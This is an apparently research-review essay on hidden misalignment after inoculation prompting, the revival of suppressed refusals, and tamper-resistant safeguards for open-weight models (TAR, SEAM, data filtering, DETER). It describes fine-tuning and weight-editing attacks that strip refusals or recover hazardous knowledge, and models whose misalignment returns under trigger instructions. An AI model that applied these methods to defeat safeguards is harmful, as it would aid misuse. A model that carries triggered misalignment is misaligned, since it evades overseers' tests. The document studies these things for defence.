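Developers use inoculation prompting to try to prevent emergent misalignment while a model is learning from bad examples. They add an instruction to each example, asking for the bad behaviour or making it acceptable, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. If the prompt asks for insecure code, learning to write it should be less likely to make the model malicious in general.

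This could work for two reasons. The instruction may explain the bad examples so well that no broader misalignment develops. Or the misalignment may develop as usual while the model learns to show it only when the instruction is present. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because they leave out the instruction, and without it the model behaves well in both cases.

Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of a switch in several experiments. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The model then behaved well without a special prompt, but gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful. These harmless instructions are the more convincing evidence because they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Misbehaviour under the malicious instruction would prove little, since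 that instruction asks for it.

It can also be hard to predict which instructions will trigger the behaviour. In another experiment, the training data gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler, and without inoculation the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with an instruction about role-play, most versions rarely or never did so unless the instruction was restored, when they did so nearly every time. An instruction with the opposite meaning often brought the persona back too, as did some that shared only a few words with the original.

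The pattern was weaker for general misalignment. The rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the instruction was restored. With a differently worded inoculation instruction, the persona disappeared in every version of the model and came back only under prompts very close to that instruction.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train its Claude models and has reported that the method reduces emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Its training differs from most of these experiments because the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tested the two differences separately, using false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, 11.6% of its responses were misaligned under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Learning from its own answers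 also stopped it from reacting to the other instructions they tried. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers with written reasoning, the rate was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when they removed the reasoning from the same answers.

These changes seem to weaken the switch and make it harder to trigger by accident, without removing it. Anthropic applies the method during full reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test, so their rates are a poor guide to how much misalignment remains hidden in a production model.

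## Whether attackers and defenders gain equally

A few examples can take away a model's refusals and a few others can bring them back, so research on revival seems likely to help attackers and defenders alike. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Training mostly suppresses behaviour without removing it.
2. Reviving a suppressed behaviour costs far less than teaching it for the first time.
3. The same mechanism carries harmful and safe revival.
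4. Better methods of revival therefore help both sides.

Even if all of this is true, attackers and defenders may not gain equally, because they have different access to the model and need to achieve different things.

### How well the premises hold up

For refusals, the evidence of suppression is good. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, probes for harmfulness kept 97% to 113% of their original separation in all 138 fine-tuned models, even though one model complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

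The best evidence against the first premise concerns a model's general tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data had made them more or less aligned. After post-training, all of them received further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally stayed as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data. If post-training had only suppressed the tendencies from pretraining, this further training might have brought them back. Other kinds of harmless training might still do so. Even so, the first premise is safer as a claim about refusals and most unlearned knowledge than about everything post-training changes.

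One objection to the second premise is that researchers tend to measure the part of a behaviour that takes little training to restore. Refusals are short and similar, so a model can relearn them without recovering everything else that safety training taught. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned model in about 35 training steps by their main measure, but some other measures took much longer to recover. When they used health advice for the realignment, the "toxic persona" feature became less active but did not return to its original level. The premise still holds if it covers only what training suppressed. Whatever comes back slowly may be partly lost, and the training needed to restore it has to be estimated separately.

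For the third premise, the most direct evidence comes from *Safety at One Shot*. The single safety example with which Zhang and colleagues restored refusals worked equally well whether they had damaged the model with a hundred harmful examples or a thousand. To find out why, they split the gradient from one safety example into separate directions with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and computed how much of it lies in the first k:

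share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

In four models, the first 20 directions contained 86% to 95% of the gradient. The main directions pointed almost exactly opposite to the gradients from harmful examples, and moving the weights along 20 directions was enough to restore safety. We would expect this if attackers and defenders were acting on the same mechanism in opposite directions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found less symmetry between attack and repair. They used six fine-tuning methods to make four open-weight models unsafe, and the same six to repair two of them. Different methods worked best for each. Thirteen harmful examples were enough to badly damage some models. Repairs were often incomplete, and the most effective one lowered the general performance of a Llama model. Google's Gemma 2 resisted all but one of the attacks, but some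 repairs applied after failed attacks made it less safe.

However, the attackers had clearer examples than the defenders. The attack examples contrasted an explicit harmful answer with a standard refusal, whereas the repair examples came from general collections in which the preferred answer only had to be less harmful than the other. This difference may explain some of the defenders' disadvantage. Different methods can also act on the same mechanism, so the third premise remains plausible for refusals. It fails for unlearned knowledge, because a method that recovers facts about a pathogen does not restore refusals.

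### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory that predicts an advantage for attackers. They treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by giving priority to the largest dataset. The pretraining dataset is far larger than the alignment dataset, so a disturbance should mostly damage the model's fit to the alignment data.

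Let |D₁| be the size of the pretraining set, |D₂| the size of the alignment set, and ΔKLᵢ the change in the distance between the model's outputs and dataset i when someone adds a little more training. Up to a constant factor, the theory gives

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂.

If the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data should change about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less. They call the tendency to return to the pretraining distribution *elasticity*.

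The theorem assumes that a model trains on all the datasets together and that the data has a particular statistical form. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, which can give the latest data far more influence than its size suggests. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect elasticity in real models, but experiments are needed to show whether they have it.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, *resistance*, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so moving it forward into alignment is harder than moving it back. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment). The training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons,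 across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so if the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, inverse alignment would have a lower loss even without any pull towards pretraining.

*Rebound* means that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it returns when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The researchers trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The same happened with models trained to write positive film reviews. A model with a higher starting score has more room to decline, which could explain some of the speed but not the lower final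 score. Rebound was also stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of one small model that had seen more pretraining data. If the trend continues in much larger models, adding more safety training of the same kind may not make them harder to attack.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), training on harmless examples with large gradients damaged safety more than training on examples with moderate gradients, and left the models closer to their pretrained versions. For a Llama model, the distance to the pretrained version was 0.51 after training on the large-gradient examples and 0.68 after training on the moderate-gradient ones. But the distance to the aligned version was only 0.14 even in the worse case, so the model had moved only a small part of the way back. Bach and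 colleagues also tested whether gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones, and found a modest effect in the last layer and none in the middle layers. Many of the damaging examples required very short answers from models that usually wrote long ones, so the mismatch in format may explain part of the result.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports no sign of elasticity. Models with well-aligned pretraining would have stayed aligned even if elasticity were real, since they had nothing worse to return to. More importantly, the other models did not drift back toward their pretrained behavior. Elasticity may still occur under deliberate attacks, which these experiments did not include.

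### Whether returning refusals contradict the theory

Guo and colleagues needed fewer examples to restore refusals than they had used to break them. If pretraining influenced behavior strongly and alignment data only weakly, restoring refusals should have taken more examples than breaking them.

A supporter of the theory could answer that it concerns how well a model fits whole datasets. A few refusals hardly affect the fit to trillions of words, so pretraining may put up little resistance to them. They could also answer that people in the pretraining text often decline requests, so refusing is part of what the model returns to. However, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the direction that controls refusal in a finished model with an early version of that direction in 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining. The overlap stayed at about 0.14 to 0.16, where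 1 would mean the same direction. Post-training therefore seems to build most of this control, so a model whose refusals come back is unlikely to be returning to pretraining.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have a better explanation. In their account, each training step changes the probability of an aligned answer through a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

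R = −p · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σ bᵢ²,

where p is the probability of an aligned answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next words in aligned and misaligned answers. When p is high, R is negative and pushes the model away from alignment. When p is low, it pushes the other way. The push is stronger when the answers are uniform. If a model has one possible refusal, Σ aᵢ² is 1, but with ten equally likely ones it is only 0.1. As this predicts, models that had learned a single fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied ones, even when the later training consisted of harmless instructions.

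Their experiments also show that a model's earlier training affects how quickly it changes later. They trained models towards safety, reversed the training until behaviour was back at its starting level, and then trained towards safety again. Models with more safety training in the first stage improved faster in the third, although all of them looked the same when that stage began. They still gave higher probability to the original safe answers than the base model did. Similarly, the longer a model had trained on bad advice, the faster emergent misalignment returned after it seemed to have been removed.

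Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining can't explain these traces on its own. The third stage used the same kind of data as the first, so some of the speed may come from remembered wording. The experiments also cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters and limited amounts of fine-tuning. Even so, the traces fit the quick return of refusals better than elasticity does. The return of refusals is evidence against the idea that models readily revert only to their pretrained state, but not against the weaker claim that the effects of training on a small alignment set are easy to disturb. Models seem to return easily to states they have been in before, which can help either attackers or defenders.

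### Where the gains become unequal

If attackers and defenders can each undo the other's work with a few dozen examples, training the model last matters much more than being slightly more efficient. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran five rounds of attack and repair on a Llama model. Later attacks left the model somewhat less unsafe than earlier attacks had, later repairs left it somewhat less safe than earlier repairs had, and its general performance fell modestly. The work became harder for both sides, but the model still behaved as its most recent training had taught it.

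Before an attack, defenders can try to protect the parts of the network that produce refusals. Lee (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this by preventing certain layers from changing. After training on a hundred harmful examples, all six models still refused almost nothing, because the damage had moved to layers outside the protected region. A repair applied after the attack restored refusals in four models. Acting after the attack therefore gives defenders a large advantage, but an attacker who knew what the repair would be could adapt and defeat it. A detector meant to recognise such cases missed most of the failed repairs on the Llama model where Lee tested it. Protecting layers did help when a few harmful examples had got into the training data by accident.

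Attackers also have the advantage that they may need only one success, while defenders need good behaviour on every input. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails on one request in 1,000, a test of 300 requests has a 74% chance of finding no failures, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. The defender's odds can be worse in practice because failures may cluster around unusual prompts, as they did in the models that Dubiński and colleagues found to be misaligned only in certain contexts.

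An attacker needs more than one success to cause a complex harm. Someone following a 20-step technical procedure needs every step to be right, and if each answer is correct 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 12%. A novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. Like an attacker pursuing a simpler harm, an auditor looking for a hidden capability needs only one success, since that proves the capability exists.

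Defenders can need less information than attackers, but only if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Restoring a model's refusals may take only a few bits, whereas teaching it missing technical knowledge usually takes many more. An attacker who removes the refusals from a model that never learned virology still has to teach it the subject. If the model already knows virology, the attacker may only need to remove the refusals, which takes as little information as restoring them.

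### Four kinds of access

A closed model without fine-tuning access is the best case for defenders. The company can fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities, repair what it finds and test the result, while outsiders can only send prompts. Better prompting methods could help attackers, but most methods based on weights or activations help them only if they lead to prompts that also work on the closed model. Defenders therefore gain much more than attackers if the company does this work.

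If the company offers fine-tuning, attackers gain an easy way to revive harmful behaviour. But the company can repair each customer's model after fine-tuning and before making it available. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Harmless training on database queries had raised the attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%. Training on ten safety examples, the minimum the service accepts, brought it back to 0% and left performance on the task almost unchanged.

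The researchers tested attacks on smaller open models. In one, the attacker had trained the model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger. For a Llama model, the repair lowered the attack success rate with the trigger from 92.7% to 0%. For a Mistral model, it lowered the rate from 82.4% to 18.2%, compared with 23.6% before the attack. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which trigger to test, and a company may not. Defenders probably keep an advantage in this case as long as they also monitor how customers use the models.

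Stealing a model shifts the advantage to the attacker. The thief makes the last changes to the model, where the company can't see them, and the company can't repair or withdraw the copy. But theft limits the number of attackers, at least until the thief shares the file, and running a very large model requires expensive hardware.

Attackers and defenders have the same power over a model that anyone can download. Ji and colleagues warn that advanced methods of inverse alignment would make aligned models much easier to break and would upset the balance between attack and defence for open models. Some defenders gain too. A hospital that downloads a model from an unknown source can repair it before using it, so the hospital makes the last change to that copy. But the repair protects only the hospital's own users and doesn't affect an attacker's copy. Better revival methods therefore favour attackers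 in cases of deliberate misuse if the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, which makes it much more important to remove that knowledge before release.

Attackers and defenders thus gain unequally in all four cases, even though the premises of the equal-gains thesis are largely true of refusals. Both sides can revive latent dispositions, but who benefits depends mostly on who controls the final copy of the model.

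### Publishing methods of revival

The first reason to publish attacks is that auditors need strong ones. An auditor who uses weak methods may declare a model safe when a better method would have revived the dangerous ability. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone, because a model that looks repaired may become misaligned again very easily. Publication also lets independent auditors check a developer's claims and other researchers find mistakes in a method. Publishing ways to remove refusals gives attackers little new, since they can already do so with a handful of examples.

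The case against publishing a new method is that defenders can't protect every model from it. A company can use the method to improve its next model or repair one that it hosts, but it can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a method published next year will work on those copies too. Auditors are also relatively few, so developers and researchers could share a dangerous method with them privately. Attackers would gain most from a method that recovers knowledge that had seemed out of reach, but such a method is also especially valuable to auditors.

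Publishing only some of the details is a reasonable compromise. Zhang, Li and colleagues published their code and planned to release their harmful questions and answers for research, but did not distribute the misaligned models. Open publication of work on refusals probably helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacks already take few resources and many defenders still lack good repairs and tests. When a method is the first to recover seriously dangerous knowledge from a model already available for download, researchers should publish how much it recovered and what resources it required, but give the working details only to the developer and trusted auditors. Other developers would then know that the safeguard had failed, without giving attackers the means to exploit it.

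## Making harmful knowledge absent or slow to recover

Developers who publish a model's weights can't repair the copies that attackers change, so they have to build the protection into the weights before release. They can try to suppress harmful behaviour firmly enough that the suppression survives tampering, but its success depends on how well they predict the attacks. They can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge at all, so that an attacker has to supply it, whatever method they use.

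### Training against simulated attacks

A well-known attempt to make suppression last is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, for instance a form of unlearning similar to RMU, and repeatedly simulates attacks on it. In each round, a copy of the model goes through a short course of harmful fine-tuning, 64 steps long in the main experiments. TAR measures how much of the unwanted ability the copy has regained, then adjusts the original weights so that such an attack would achieve less. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

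λ_T · 𝔼_attack[L_T(attack(θ))] + λ_R · L_R(θ).

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and L_T is high if the attacked model shows the unwanted ability. L_R is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have stayed the same. The λs weight the terms, as in the unlearning loss. TAR measures L_T at attack(θ), whereas ordinary safety training would measure it at θ.

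Computing exactly how attack(θ) depends on θ would require backpropagating through every step of the attack. TAR instead treats the change the attack makes to the weights as fixed, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of L_T mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success when they trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack. When they instead trained the copy to be as bad as possible at predicting hazardous text, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell again.

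TAR was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which had not been simulated in training. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Topic | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
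| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

The protection reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR that protects refusals instead of suppressing knowledge was much less effective. After five attacks, its average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

The figures after the attacks are averages, so they overstate how well the defence would hold against an attacker, who would use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR's resistance varied against attacks that train only a small set of added parameters.

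### How durability claims failed

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published tests of TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. They tested the models that each defence's developers had released, using only the kind of attack that the defence was meant to withstand.

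The original test of RepNoise always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two settings, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. According to the original paper, two had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on hazardous biology to only about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts at each attack exceeded 60%. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were probably accurate. But an attacker can easily make five attempts, and an attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

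The attacks also succeeded more reliably when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with widely used software or slightly altered the training settings. Part of TAR's protection had come from instability during the attack. The first steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could regain much harmful knowledge. A more stable attack avoided this.

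Fine-tuning TAR's model on the retain set, the biology text it was supposed to keep, also recovered most of its accuracy on hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues found the same pattern for simpler unlearning methods. The recovery suggests that TAR had left much of the hazardous knowledge in the weights.

An attacker could get harmful knowledge out of the first released version of TAR's model without tampering with it. The model scored at chance on questions in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put them in its usual chat format and had graders read the full answers. TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology text had contaminated the retain set, and they released a second version without this weakness. But the second version often gave garbled answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is.

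Both versions had lost abilities that the original evaluation did not cover. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 74.4% to 1.5% in the first version and 4.8% in the second, although the MMLU score fell only from 65.7% to about 55%. The safeguard had also weakened the model's original refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered rose from 22.2% to 58.3% in the first version and 32.2% in the second.

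Qi and colleagues recommend limiting each claim of tamper resistance to stated attacks, rather than dismissing the approach. Safes are rated this way, and one common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues quote the TAR paper as originally claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version, which cites their critique and contains the results in the table above, claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

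### A model that breaks when attacked

SEAM, the method that Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, propose, allows the attacker to train the model but makes the training ruin it. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to make harmful answers more likely changes the weights by −η·g_a. The loss on ordinary answers then changes by approximately

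−η · (g_a · g_b) = −η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the attack slightly improves the model's ordinary abilities. If they point in opposite directions, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

Lowering L_ul makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up is the loss on refusals of the same harmful requests, and α and β are weights. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model's general performance collapsed during the safeguard training itself. When they left out the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities, so this term makes the model self-destruct.

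Before any attack, SEAM lowered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%, and users could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. The next table shows a demanding test, in which the attacker's examples came from categories of harm absent from SEAM's training. Each pair of numbers gives a harmfulness score and then the general score, both out of 100.

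| Strength of attack | Unprotected model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30. No attack in their main tests met both conditions, but the weakest attack in the table narrowly did. SEAM also limited harmfulness to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the unprotected model, when a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were harmless.

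Self-destruction is a limited deterrent because an attacker who ruins one copy loses only a single training run and can start again from the downloaded file. SEAM therefore works only if every attack either fails or destroys the model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether someone could design an attack that adds a specific harmful ability while preserving the model's other abilities.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

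TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past both without any training. They used two known kinds of attack, separately and together. One edits the weights directly to weaken refusal, and the other interferes with how an answer begins.

The success rates ranged from 16% to 96% across three sets of harmful requests and several model families. Without an attack, they were mostly below 10%, though one model with TAR already answered 29% of the requests in one set. Editing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM raised the success rate to between 73% and 96%, nearly as high as for the same model without SEAM.

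TAR resisted better, but it is hard to tell how much better, because the paper reports its rate on the same set of requests as 33% in one place and 77% in another. The rates for editing the weights also count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked on it. This generous count does not fully explain the result, because ten variants chosen beforehand on other requests recovered 85% of the full rate on average.

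Kuo and colleagues explain that the safeguards left in place the harmful knowledge from pretraining, so a defence against fine-tuning blocks only one way of reaching it. The experiments support this for the kinds of harm that most chat models know about. They provide less evidence about expert knowledge of weapons, because Kuo and colleagues tested the version of TAR that protects refusals, and another language model judged the answers for harmfulness, not correctness.

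They also propose adding one of their attacks to the safeguard training, which lowers the success rates by 10% to 20%. This has the same problem as TAR. Training against one kind of attack helps against that kind, but if the knowledge is still in the model, a single kind of attack left out of the training can be enough to recover it.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning harmful knowledge in the first place, so that there would be none to recover. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

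The filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents that contain fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that look hazardous in context, so a paper on crop disease might mention several pathogens and still pass. The full filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

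O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was equally strict in the main part but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%.

The researchers took more care than most to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they left the list of options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test and showed no clear loss of ability outside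 biology.

The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues reported that this was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. They also compared filtering with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal representations behind an unwanted output. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking but did not bring out hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. Since such text can't teach virology, the circuit-broken models must have kept knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

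However, attacks that alter the filtered models' activations were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge of biology.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This had no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions.

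Running ten thousand steps takes little computation. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost roughly $200. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder to obtain than computation. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. But nobody knows how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

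### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use knowledge that the user supplies, as in the virology textbook example. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the right passage. With that passage in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could simply read it. A model adds more if the passage is difficult or the answer requires combining several sources. Circuit-breaking was a useful defence because it made the filtered models bad at using such passages, even when they contained the answer. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

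This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers.

### Suppression during pretraining

No filter catches everything, and a model can learn a lot about a subject from documents that mention it only in passing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore combined filtering with active suppression during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

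They ranked the documents in their training data by medical content and removed those at the top until they had taken out 20% of all tokens. The most medical of the removed documents, equal to 5% of all tokens, then served as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on them, roughly

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(θ; medical text),

where ℓ is the usual prediction loss, η the current step size of ordinary training and c the strength of the suppression. This is the method that ruins finished models when developers use it for unlearning. It did little general damage here, possibly because the thousands of ordinary steps in between kept rebuilding whatever the model needed for other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six more elaborate ways of suppressing medicine in their smallest model, and none gave a better balance between resistance and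 general performance.

The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of medical research, each model needed to predict new PubMed text as well as a model trained without any filter. Models that needed more tokens were more resistant. RMU was applied to a filtered model after pretraining. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents.

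| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size tested, recovering the harmful knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. The DETER model's loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's. Its performance on biology, the subject it was meant to keep that is closest to the harmful knowledge, fell somewhat more than under filtering alone.

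A comparison in the same paper shows that a model's behaviour before an attack can be a poor guide to how well it will resist one. Training software keeps running averages of past gradients to steady its updates. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages in the smallest model, its loss on medical text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each kept its own. The model with shared averages appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge, but restoring it took no more fine-tuning. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps. Before then, the model's predictions of biology text were also useless.

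DETER's training may have created an obstacle to learning medicine, as well as leaving medical knowledge out. If it only left knowledge out, fine-tuning should take about as long as for the filtered model, or somewhat longer if the filter had let some medicine through, but the difference is 20-fold. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the models differ in how much they know or in how they organise it. If there is an obstacle, an attacker might get round it without fine-tuning, as Kuo and colleagues did with TAR and SEAM. But the attacker would still have to teach the model medicine, because DETER's model is filtered, whereas models protected by TAR and SEAM keep all their knowledge.

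The evidence is limited to one subject, small models and one pretraining run per setting. With every method, the model eventually reached the unfiltered model's level, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. On medical exam questions, the largest DETER model kept its lead over filtering until the end of the attack, but the token-filtered model had caught up with it by then.

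### Why the two filtering results differ

In DETER's experiments (Glarou and Jaggi), an attacker needed only 100,000 tokens for a filtered model to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) withstood an attack of 300 million tokens. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the second is the size of an attack that the models resisted, not the point at which they caught up.

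The loss target on PubMed text is also easier to reach than the WMDP target. To predict PubMed text well, a model mostly has to learn the vocabulary, phrasing and common themes of medical papers, which it can do quickly. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages and had not been trained specifically on PubMed, so a filtered model that trained on PubMed itself could soon match it. WMDP questions test specific expert facts. As Donoway and colleagues' measure shows, facts that rarely matter have little effect on the average loss, so a model can reach the loss target long before it has learned them.

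The models and filters also differed. The largest model in DETER had about a seventh as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion. Its unfiltered counterpart had probably learned little advanced medicine, so the filtered model needed to learn little to match it. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats and overlaps more with everyday text, so the 80% of the data left after filtering may have taught the model more of the background.

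Comparing methods within each study is therefore safer than comparing token counts between them. Each study found filtering harder to undo than the usual alternatives or a better basis for further protection, but neither gives a number that would apply to a large commercial model.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering training data has worked much less well against bad tendencies than against technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful content removed, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen comes from a small set of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily infer their contents. Insulting people or agreeing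 to a harmful request requires very little information, and that information is common in ordinary text.

A model may even need to train on some harmful material to avoid producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make each model less toxic. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

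| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
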